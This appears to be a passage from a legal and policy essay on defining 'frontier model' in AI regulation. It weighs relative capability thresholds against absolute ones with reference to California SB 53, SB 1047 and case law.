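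Releasing a model that others have overtaken may add little danger if people can already use a much stronger one. This assumes that an attacker can use the stronger model, whose developer may monitor users and refuse dangerous requests. But users can remove the safeguards from a weaker model with downloadable weights, and nobody can recall the model. Open models are about four months, or nearly five points, behind the best closed ones, so the relative measure would give them about 23 fewer days of testing.

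The annual review in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) must keep the definition of "frontier model" aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". But the law also finds that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

A relative measure also makes one company's duty depend on its rivals. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), California's Supreme Court upheld a proposal to tie firefighters' pay in Alhambra to average pay in Los Angeles. Los Angeles had to pay those wages, so it had little reason to set them carelessly. AI developers have more reason to manipulate the reference point, since a company could reduce the testing required for its next model by waiting for a rival to release a better model. The agency should at least publish B on fixed dates so developers know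 which figure applies.

An absolute measure, such as SB 1047's fixed 2024 level of performance, has the opposite fault. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that fixed thresholds eventually reach smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball expects the cost of a given capability to fall about tenfold within a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to develop today would cost $1 million in two years, and an absolute rule would apply the same requirements to its developer as to a very large company.

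A model that can help build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer spent little on it. A drafter can therefore use absolute thresholds for specific dangers and a relative measure for general testing, where the main worry is what the newest models might do. A model that gives substantial help with a pathogen would then stay under the biological controls even after many others overtook it.

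Absolute thresholds still need a procedure for lifting duties, or they will cover more and more ordinary products. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests a definition based on what regulators know, under which a model leaves the frontier category once they understand its abilities and risks. Regulators' understanding is hard to measure, but it works better as a reason to lift a duty than as a test of who is covered. For example, the agency could raise a threshold after finding that new safeguards at DNA suppliers had made an ability much less dangerous. Unlike the reports on MTOPS, the finding would have to address the harm itself, because wide availability can make a dangerous ability harder to control without making it safer.
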